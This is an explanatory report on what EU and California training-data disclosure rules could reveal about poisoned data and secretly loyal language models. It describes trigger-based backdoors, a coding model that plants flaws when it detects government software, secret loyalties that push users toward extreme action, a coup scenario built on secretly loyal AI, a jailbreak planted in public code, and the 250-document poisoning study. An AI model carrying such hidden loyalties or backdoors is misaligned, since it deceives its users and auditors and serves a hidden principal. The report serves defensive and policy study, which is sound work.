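# What training-data disclosure can and cannot reveal about poisoned or loyalty-inducing data

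## What are poisoned data, secret loyalties and training-data disclosure?

Training-data disclosure is the release of information about the data used to train an AI model. The developer (the company or institute that trains the model) may publish a few pages of description, hand over a complete copy of the data, or do something in between. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to publish at least a summary.

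Disclosure might help outsiders catch data poisoning, the deliberate placing of material in training data so that the model acquires a behaviour its developer or users do not want. Among such behaviours, some researchers worry most about a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state. How much a disclosure could reveal about either depends heavily on how developers train models and who writes the disclosure.

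### How developers train a language model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers count training text in tokens. A document is one item of that text, such as a web page, a code file or a recorded conversation. A dataset is a collection of documents gathered for one stage or purpose.

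Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes this process for six openly released models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and it gained most of its knowledge at this stage. The team's own pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, so much of the material had no human author.

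Mid-training continues the same training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens, with more long documents, more reasoning and more records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a verifier scores the results, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of their largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them into one, and finished with 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning. The model itself generates much of the text used in reinforcement learning as it trains, so a list of documents that existed beforehand leaves out part of what shaped it. A full account must also include the tasks and the scoring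 rule.

Three other models are useful for comparison because their makers reported amounts for each stage. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for matching a model's output to its training data, gives the counts for OLMo 2, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives those for SmolLM3 and Olmo 3.

| Model | Pretraining (billion tokens) | Mid-training (billion tokens) | Post-training (billion tokens) |
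|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 4,575 | 34 | 1.6 |
| SmolLM3 | 8,000 | 3,200 | 37.5 |
| Olmo 3 | 5,930 | 150 | 45 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15,100 | about 1,900 | 330 |

The counts are not fully comparable, because the OLMo 2 figure for mid-training omits sources already covered in pretraining and the K2-Horizon figure for post-training includes only fine-tuning. Even so, post-training is clearly a small share of the tokens, about one in 2,900 for OLMo 2 and about one in 50 for K2-Horizon, although it does the most to shape how a model treats its users.

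OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens are spread across 3.2 billion documents, at roughly 1,500 tokens each. A person who spent one second on each document, without stopping, would need about a century to get through them all.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines poisoning as any adversarial attack during the training stage. It dates the first known example to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which developers usually notice because its ordinary performance scores drop. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is present. It is harder to notice because the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

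A trigger can be a meaningless string of characters or a feature of the situation. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on secret modifications to AI systems, gives the example of a coding model that recognises from context that it is working on US government software and only then introduces subtle flaws. The report also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a backdoor. That would be about one in every twelve million documents in OLMo 2's pretraining data.

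Two features of these definitions limit what data disclosure can reveal. First, poisoning is defined partly by its purpose, which often can't be determined from a document. An essay admiring a politician looks much the same whether a supporter wrote it for readers or an attacker wrote it to influence a model's training. Second, NIST's definition also covers attacks that don't rely on data, in which an attacker controls the training code or tampers with the model directly. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about a model swap, in which someone trains a compromised model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate model's weights with its weights. The published account of the training data could then be accurate for the original model but not describe the one in use.

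### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users learning of the loyalty. That actor, which the paper calls the principal, might be a hostile state, a corporation or an executive at the company that built the model. The paper's companion post, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds the condition that somebody must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

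Grok 4 shows why the added condition matters. In July 2025, xAI's model turned out to be looking up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify its maker. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, though from outside it behaved much as a secretly loyal model would. A record of what went into training might settle the question where behaviour alone cannot, which is one reason to want such a record even when a model's conduct is visible.

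The definition excludes loyalties that a developer states openly, for instance in a published specification of how its model should behave. It also excludes emergent misalignment, where training gives a model bad dispositions that nobody chose and that don't serve anyone in particular.

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of circumstances in which the loyalty operates. The narrowest loyalties need a particular token, password or signal from the environment, while the broadest have the model assess every interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do. This ranges from carrying out one action fixed in advance, such as inserting a specified vulnerability into code, to deciding for itself what would best serve the principal.

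A fixed-trigger backdoor is narrow in both dimensions, because its maker chooses the trigger and the model's response in advance. The maker of a broad loyalty chooses only whose interests the model will serve, and the model determines when and how to serve them as situations arise. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that fall between the two. These models encouraged users to take extreme action in favour of one politician, but only when the users already held extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on. No fixed phrase triggers this behaviour, so the model has to infer what the user believes and who would gain from it.

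Training examples for a simple backdoor tend to repeat some pairing of signal and response, which a search can look for. Examples that teach a loyalty can be much harder to find because they can vary in wording, subject and apparent purpose. But a loyalty needs a principal, and the number of candidates is limited. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and company leaders, plus perhaps 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every technical insider counts. These are guesses, but an investigator could work through a list of that length, and no comparable list exists for triggers.

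Researchers have built narrow loyalties, but *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones. Banerjee and Aarne reserve their strongest term, "sophisticated secret loyalties", for models that scheme for a principal without any trigger. They argue that these differ from basic backdoors mainly in the model's capability, since the method of attack may be identical. On this view, poisoned data that gives today's model a crude bias could give a more capable successor a sophisticated secret loyalty. Developers would then need to inspect a dataset again before reusing it, even if it had passed an earlier inspection.

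### Who poisons, and who writes the disclosure

The value of a disclosure depends on whether its author knows about the poison and wants others to find it. There are three cases.

An outsider may poison an honest developer's data. Pretraining is the obvious stage to target, because much of the text comes from the public web and, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the attacker needs no access to the company. They describe a 2025 case in which a researcher using the name Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. But an outsider cannot ensure that a model trains on the material, since the developer's filters may remove it or the training mix may never include it. The developer has no motive to hide anything, and a sufficiently complete record will contain the poisoned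 documents, but they are hard to recognise.

An insider may instead plant the data without the developer's knowledge. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attack there usually requires inside access, though some companies also train on users' ratings, which anyone can submit. Insiders can study the filters that their material has to pass. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that companies vet post-training data less strictly than text from the web. A foreign intelligence service that recruits an employee or breaks into the company's network is in much the same position as an insider, because it too may be able to alter the records. If the records are altered, the developer publishes a false or incomplete account in good faith, and its management would presumably welcome an auditor who found the problem.

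The hardest case is when the developer's leaders plant the loyalty and also sign the disclosure. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how small groups might use AI to seize power, judges that the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from leaders of AI projects. In its central scenario, AI systems have replaced most of a company's staff, and the chief executive orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal without any other human knowing. This removes one of the ordinary safeguards against a false corporate statement, employees who know it is false. Even at a fully staffed company, Banerjee and Aarne note, senior leaders can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. They cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud as one precedent.

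Banerjee and Aarne nonetheless rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders, including executives, as moderately likely. They disagree with Forethought less than it seems, because they are ranking all kinds of attempts on AI systems, including sabotage, while Forethought is asking who could use a secretly loyal model to stage a coup. For disclosure, who controls the records matters more than which attacker is most likely. The same state could poison public web pages or recruit an engineer, and these call for different checks.

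### Five levels of disclosure

A developer can give outsiders more or less to work with. At each level an outsider holds the following:

- Public summary: the developer's own description of the training content, which in the EU follows a template from the European Commission.
- Manifest: a complete list of the items in a dataset, usually with a source for each and a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
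- Commitment: a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the whole dataset without revealing it, so that later changes show.
- Access to the full data: the documents themselves, to read, search and test.
- Training transcript: the data in the order in which the model met them, together with the code, the settings and the saved intermediate models (checkpoints) of the training run.

These forms of disclosure are only roughly ordered by how much they reveal. A commitment on its own reveals less to an outsider about the content than a public summary does. But it prevents the developer from quietly substituting a different dataset later, and it lets the developer offer an inclusion proof, a short demonstration that a given document belongs to the committed dataset. A manifest is also far more useful if it includes provenance records, which show where each item came from, who or what produced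 it and who has changed it since.

None of the first four levels connects the data to the model. An outsider could have every document on a developer's list and still have only the developer's word that the model was trained on those documents and no others. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses the name Proof-of-Training-Data for any procedure that would let a developer convince a verifier of this.

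Such a proof is built from the training transcript, which *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) writes as T = {M, D, W}. M is the settings of the run (including the random seed), D is the sequence of training data, and W is information produced during training, such as snapshots of the weights. The final weights follow almost deterministically from M and D, so in principle a verifier could repeat the training and check whether it produces the same model. Repeating it in full would take as much computing as the original run, and the developer would probably refuse to reveal the data and settings.

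A few developers voluntarily publish nearly all of it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they released every stage, checkpoint and data point behind their models. The K2 Team released 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs and 21.6 terabytes of training data. For mid-training and post-training, however, the K2 Team's list of released artifacts points to software that can regenerate the data. Regenerated text may differ from the text the model was trained on, and the differences could include a few hundred altered documents.

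## What do the EU and California rules make developers publish?

The EU's AI Act requires developers to complete a form with numerical thresholds, while California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) lists twelve topics and lets developers decide how much to write about each. Neither law requires them to release the data itself, a manifest or a commitment.

### Why the EU wants a summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, as large language models can. Every developer that places one on the EU market must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's other duties but not this one.

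The European Commission issued the template in July 2025, after a consultation that drew more than 430 responses. According to its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary is meant to make training data more transparent and to help people enforce their rights under EU law. The notice puts copyright first, because authors and publishers need to know what a developer used before they can act, and data protection second. It also mentions companies that want to check the diversity of the data behind a model they build on, and customers who want to know whether a developer trained on their data. The notice doesn't mention poisoning, and its closest reference to security is that researchers might use a summary to assess the "potential risks and harms" of the data.

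Under Recital 107, the passage of the Act that explains the duty, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets. Any vagueness in the template is therefore usually deliberate.

### The template, part by part

The summary covers data from every training stage, from pretraining to post-training, and from every kind of source, whether or not copyright protects it. It leaves out material that a model looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from it.

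The first part covers general information. The developer names itself, the model, and any earlier model it modified, and gives the date the model reached the EU market. It also describes the types of content and the languages, states the latest collection date, and ticks a box for the amount of data in each medium.

| Medium | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (tokens) | under 1 billion | 1 billion to 10 trillion | over 10 trillion |
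| Images | under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | over 1 billion |
| Audio (hours) | under 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |
| Video (hours) | under 10,000 | 10,000 to 1 million | over 1 million |

The middle band for text spans a factor of 10,000. OLMo 2, trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, would fall in the same band as a model trained on two billion. Developers report one band for all their sources combined and need not disclose how much came from each, so a reader cannot tell whether a given source supplied half the text or almost none of it.

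The second part lists the sources under six headings. Public datasets are those that a third party has compiled and anyone can download free, such as snapshots of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The developer must name and link to each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that medium, measured after filtering. A developer therefore never has to name more than 33 for any one medium. If a model's public text datasets came to 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be 300 billion, and the developer would only have to give a general description of the smaller datasets.

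Developers can disclose less about private datasets. If a developer has signed commercial licences with rightsholders, it need only say so and tick the types of media covered. The European Commission reasons that these rightsholders already know their work is being used, since they are parties to the contracts. For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, the developer must name the main ones whose use is already public knowledge and describe the rest in general terms.

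Developers must give the most detail under the heading for scraped data. They name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) and describe their purpose and behaviour, such as whether they respect paywalls. They also give the period of collection and the kinds of site visited, and must list the top 10% of all domain names scraped, ranked by how much content each one supplied. A developer that scraped a million domains would leave out 900,000. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer, so the 1,000 cap applies to those that scraped more than 20,000 domains.

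Each entry gives only the main domain, such as example.com, so a single entry covers everything on a blogging platform or code-hosting site, whoever wrote it. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer rightsholders who ask whether their domains below the cut-off were scraped. The list covers only scraping by the developer or on its behalf. A developer that downloads Common Crawl reports it as a single public dataset and lists no domains for it.

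Under the user data heading, the developer states, with a yes or no, whether it trained on people's interactions with the model and whether it trained on data from its other products. If either answer is yes, it describes the services in general terms. The heading does not cover data that customers supply to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose.

Synthetic data means the output of another AI model, including AI feedback during reinforcement learning. The developer names the generating models if they are on the market. For other models, such as its own unreleased ones, it gives some information, including a general description of their training data if it knows what they were trained on and rightsholders need the description. The disclosure for the 10 trillion synthetic tokens behind K2-Horizon might be only a few lines long.

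The last heading, for other sources, covers scanned books, labels from hired workers and human feedback for reinforcement learning. Much of the human-made post-training data would go here. Developers describe it in a free-form paragraph, and no threshold sets what they must name.

The third part of the template covers only data processing relevant to legal compliance. The developer explains how it respected copyright holders who had opted out of text and data mining, and describes in general terms how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. The template expressly excludes the selection of data to make the model more capable. A filter for suspected poisoned data would not obviously fit under copyright or illegal content, though every section has an optional box where a developer could mention one.

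### Dates, checks and fines

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the summary is due by the day a model reaches the EU market. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. If they no longer have some of the information, or retrieving it would be disproportionately hard, they may say what is missing and justify the omission. The AI Office could not begin enforcement until 2 August 2026.

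Developers often keep training a model after its release. They must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change, but only if the new data changes what the summary should contain. The bands are so wide that a developer could do a lot of extra post-training without having to change the summary. A company that modifies someone else's model, and so becomes legally responsible for the result, describes only the data it used for the modification and names the original model. A reader may therefore need summaries from two or more companies to learn about all the data behind the modified model.

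Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the AI Office can also demand corrections. The European Commission says the office may verify that a developer has filled in the template correctly, but will not review individual works or check whether the developer trained on particular content. Developers are expected to report accurately and in good faith.

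### California's twelve items

California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use must post documentation on its website before Californians can use the system, even if it is free. The duty reaches back to systems released since 1 January 2022. "Training" includes testing, validation and fine-tuning, so the law covers some data that the EU template does not. The documentation must contain a "high-level summary" of the datasets, including:

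1. their sources or owners;
2. how they serve the system's intended purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which a range will do (or an estimate, if the dataset keeps changing);
4. the types of data points, meaning the kinds of label or, for unlabelled data, its general characteristics;
5. whether they contain anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain;
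6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers without identifying anyone;
9. whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified them, and for what purpose;
10. the period of collection, and whether collection continues;
11. the dates on which the developer first used them;
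12. whether the developer used synthetic data, or still does.

A developer could arguably answer five of these items (5 to 8 and 12) with yes or no. California requires more detail than the EU about data cleaning, because developers must give the purpose of any processing, not just the steps they took to meet legal duties. It requires less detail about sources, because the text sets no size above which a developer must name a dataset or website.

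The legislature chose this looseness. According to the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup, an earlier version of the bill called for a "description of each dataset", which the legislature replaced with the high-level summary. The firm argues that a single summary of all the datasets would fit poorly with the law's text and purpose, but it expects some developers to say that this is enough.

California's AB 2013 exempts three kinds of system: those whose sole purpose is security and integrity, those whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in US airspace, and those built for national security, military or defence purposes and usable only by a federal body. It does not exempt small companies. According to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a client note from the law firm Goodwin, the law seems to reach well beyond the makers of large models, to companies that adapt other people's models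 for their own products.

AB 2013 has no penalty clause and names no enforcement agency. Lawyers expect the attorney general to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the state's justice department has asked for money to do so. The law also has no exemption for trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* points out.

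### What regulators can ask for in confidence

In the EU, regulators can obtain a fuller account than the public gets. Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI sets its minimum content. On data, the documentation must cover:

- the type and provenance of the data;
- the methods of curation, such as cleaning and filtering;
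- the number of data points and their main characteristics;
- how the developer obtained and selected the data;
- measures to detect unsuitable data sources and identifiable biases.

The item on unsuitable sources could plausibly cover a developer's defences against poisoning, which the public template does not require it to describe. The developer gives the documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to count as posing "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers on the scale of the EU market.

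Under Article 91, the Commission may also request any additional information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. If that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model directly and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses, or that supplies incorrect or misleading information, faces the same maximum fine as one that fails to publish a summary.

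Even so, Annex XI calls for a description, so a developer can comply without preparing a manifest, and "provenance" need not mean a record for each item. The articles on the Commission's powers mention source code but not training datasets. The Commission could try to obtain part of a dataset under Article 91, which is broad enough to allow the attempt, but it would have to explain why it needed the data to assess compliance.

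California's AB 2013 has no confidential tier, so developers must publish everything the law requires them to disclose. By contrast, SB 53, a separate California law on advanced AI models, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

### What developers have published

Few developers published summaries of their training content in the first months of the EU rule. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026, more than five months after the rule took effect. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, the companies they checked first, but found four from smaller developers. They also found a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that resembled the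 EU's template but did not claim to be a public summary.

They scored these five documents on 242 points. Some points covered simple matters, such as whether the developer had given its name, and others covered how clear or complete an answer was. Each point earned 1, 0.5 or 0, and important questions carried more weight. They averaged the results into one score for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it). One evaluator did the scoring and another verified it.

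| Document | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 data summary | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The Phi-4 file lacked whole sections. It had a sentence about Microsoft following the laws on personal information where the developer should have said whether it used public data. The four labelled summaries had mostly minor faults, such as an answer in the wrong field or a reference to an outside paper instead of a list.

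A developer can get a high score by filling in the form well, even if it reveals little. Bria AI received an A for usefulness after reporting that it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires almost nothing. The scoring also did not compare summaries with the training data, so it could not have detected a well-written summary that was false.

The largest developers have since begun to publish. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Both are marked as first versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report that accompanies a release, is dated 23 April, so the GPT-5.5 summary seems to have come about three months late.

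A third document, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), followed on 2 September. OpenAI writes that its disclosures about the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission allows one summary to cover several versions if the content would be identical for each. But OpenAI is vouching for training that it may not have done yet, and if it reuses the summary for a later version, readers will not learn what data went into the update.

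California's law produced statements sooner, but they are less detailed. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers the company's systems together. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives the total as "trillions of tokens". Popular AI reports, citing the same statement, that OpenAI began collecting data around 2018. Anthropic posted its own statement at about the same time as OpenAI. Sokhansanj describes both statements as high-level and general, OpenAI's "particularly so". PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that neither company gave detailed information about particular datasets.

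xAI put its disclosure in a document about its safety framework, where it too names broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material. Some smaller firms have been more methodical. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) takes the twelve items in order, but its entry on sources still amounts to "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", with no dataset named. These early statements may set the standard, because Goodwin expects other developers to model theirs on what OpenAI and Anthropic did. The attorney general had given no guidance by January 2026 on whether that was enough.

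### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It published its limited disclosure the next day, and in January it asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case went on. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out three arguments.

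xAI's first argument is that AB 2013 takes its property without the compensation that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires. It says that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets, valuable because competitors don't know them. For example, any developer training a model on law would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might think of less obvious collections of the same material, and those who did would have an edge. Forced publication would take this property because information stops being a trade secret once it is public. xAI adds that it began building its datasets in early 2023, before anyone had introduced the bill.

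xAI's second argument is that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, including about facts. xAI says the law compels it to speak on a particular subject and favours some viewpoints by exempting security, aviation and defence systems. It wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. It also says the law would fail a less strict test, because consumers care how a model performs and only competitors could use a list of datasets.

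Finally, xAI argues that AB 2013 is too vague to obey because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and leaves companies unable to tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product, which states have long been able to require under a less demanding test. It says they help people compare systems and trace the possible sources of a model's biases or limitations. It also says that AB 2013 asks only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified any specific secret it would have to reveal. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed on appeal with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the law to an ingredient label. The groups want the court to use the lenient *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court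 case, for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes the order in detail. xAI did win on the preliminary question of whether it had the right to sue, which the state had disputed. The judge found a credible risk of enforcement because xAI had disclosed a little, wanted to disclose no more, and had no promise from the state not to enforce the law against it.

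The judge accepted that datasets might qualify as trade secrets but found xAI's account too abstract. The company had not said that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. On the speech claim, he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial public interest and be no more extensive than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, but an injunction requires that success be likely. The vagueness claim failed at this stage, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

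xAI's trade-secret argument is the weaker of its two main claims, at least while enforcement stays light. Sokhansanj observes that if the attorney general accepts statements like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI will struggle to show that compliance costs it anything. The free-speech argument could matter far more widely. If the court applied strict scrutiny and struck down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

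A win for California might not do much to help a more demanding law. The state is defending AB 2013 largely by arguing that it requires so little. That defence would not work for a rule that made developers publish a manifest, because a manifest is a complete list of sources, which xAI says it has to keep secret.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends. Developers still have to publish in the meantime.

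## How little data is enough to implant a behaviour?

A few hundred documents can implant a simple backdoor in a model that trains on hundreds of billions of tokens. The main evidence is an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body) and the Alan Turing Institute. Later experiments needed much more data to implant more complicated behaviours, and there is still no estimate of how much a broad secret loyalty would require.

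### The 250-document study

Researchers had usually described poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data the attacker controls, for example 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would work regardless of dataset size.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be roughly the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and ran every combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

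The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. This behaviour is fairly harmless, and the team could check for it during pretraining. Many of the more worrying backdoors, such as one that makes a model write flawed code, only show up reliably after further training.

The team measured success by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain of each token as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. Each model continued 300 test passages, with and without the trigger. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down.

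The backdoor did not work reliably at any model size with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Charts in Anthropic's own account of the study show that models given 500 poisoned documents began producing gibberish between about 25% and 55% of the way through training, and those given 250 between about 45% and 75%. Across both groups, the models had by then been trained on about 110 to 280 poisoned documents.

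The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the share in the largest run:

- Poisoned tokens: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000
- All training tokens: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion
- Poisoned share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. Their share of the largest model's training data was more than 20 times smaller, yet the backdoor worked at least as well.

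The team then directly varied the share of poisoned samples, from 0.1% to 5% of the new training data. They took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters from the openly released Pythia family and trained it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples a model was trained on, even if it was also trained on far more clean text. Packing many poisoned samples into one batch made each of them less effective. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, but they doubt that real attacks would put enough poisoned samples in each batch for this to matter.

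### Why a count is worse than a percentage

If attackers had to control a fixed share of the data, larger datasets would be safer, because attackers would have to supply more text. If they need only a fixed number of documents, their task stays the same as datasets grow, while defenders have more text to search. The table compares the two rules at the study's average document length.

| Training run | Tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
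|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in the study | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| Largest model in the study | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 4,575 billion | about 2.7 million | 0.000009% |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15,100 billion | about 9 million | 0.000003% |

The last two rows only show the arithmetic, since the study did not test whether 250 documents would be enough at that scale.

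Larger models train on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also learn more from each example, and these two effects seem to offset each other. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so the model probably has few chances to unlearn the response.

A threshold can also help defenders, because a filter that removed 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which failed to implant the behaviour at every model size tested. But an attacker might insert more than 250, so a reliable filter would have to catch nearly all of them.

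The percentage does matter for a cruder kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted pretraining data affects a model's general quality. They define the damage as

Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) ÷ P_clean − 1,

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens and P is the model's perplexity on clean text. In their experiments Δ was approximately C × ε^a, where the fitted constants C and a varied with the model's size and how long it had trained. The simplest theory predicts a = 2, so that halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter, but the fitted exponents weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because rare, extreme examples carry much of the information in the data.

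Under any rule of this form, damage shrinks with the poisoned share of the data, so a few hundred documents among billions are unlikely to noticeably change ordinary performance scores.

### What the study left open

After a model trains on poisoned documents during pretraining, it trains on a lot of other data. In the German experiment, once the backdoor had reached almost 100% success, the team trained the model on only clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate slowly fell, at a speed that varied with how the team had mixed in the poison. They had only three mixtures to compare and drew no conclusion about the cause.

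Souly and colleagues did not put any of their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they say earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive it was inconclusive. One group had found that gibberish backdoors survived fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Another had found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but that group had implanted them after pretraining.

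The study also leaves a gap in scale, since the largest K2-Horizon model trained on 58 times as many tokens as the study's largest model. Developers now use more data for each parameter too. OLMo 2 32B trained on about 143 tokens per parameter, while no model in the study trained on more than about 40. The clean text in today's training data might therefore dilute poison more than these experiments could show. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

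### From gibberish to actions

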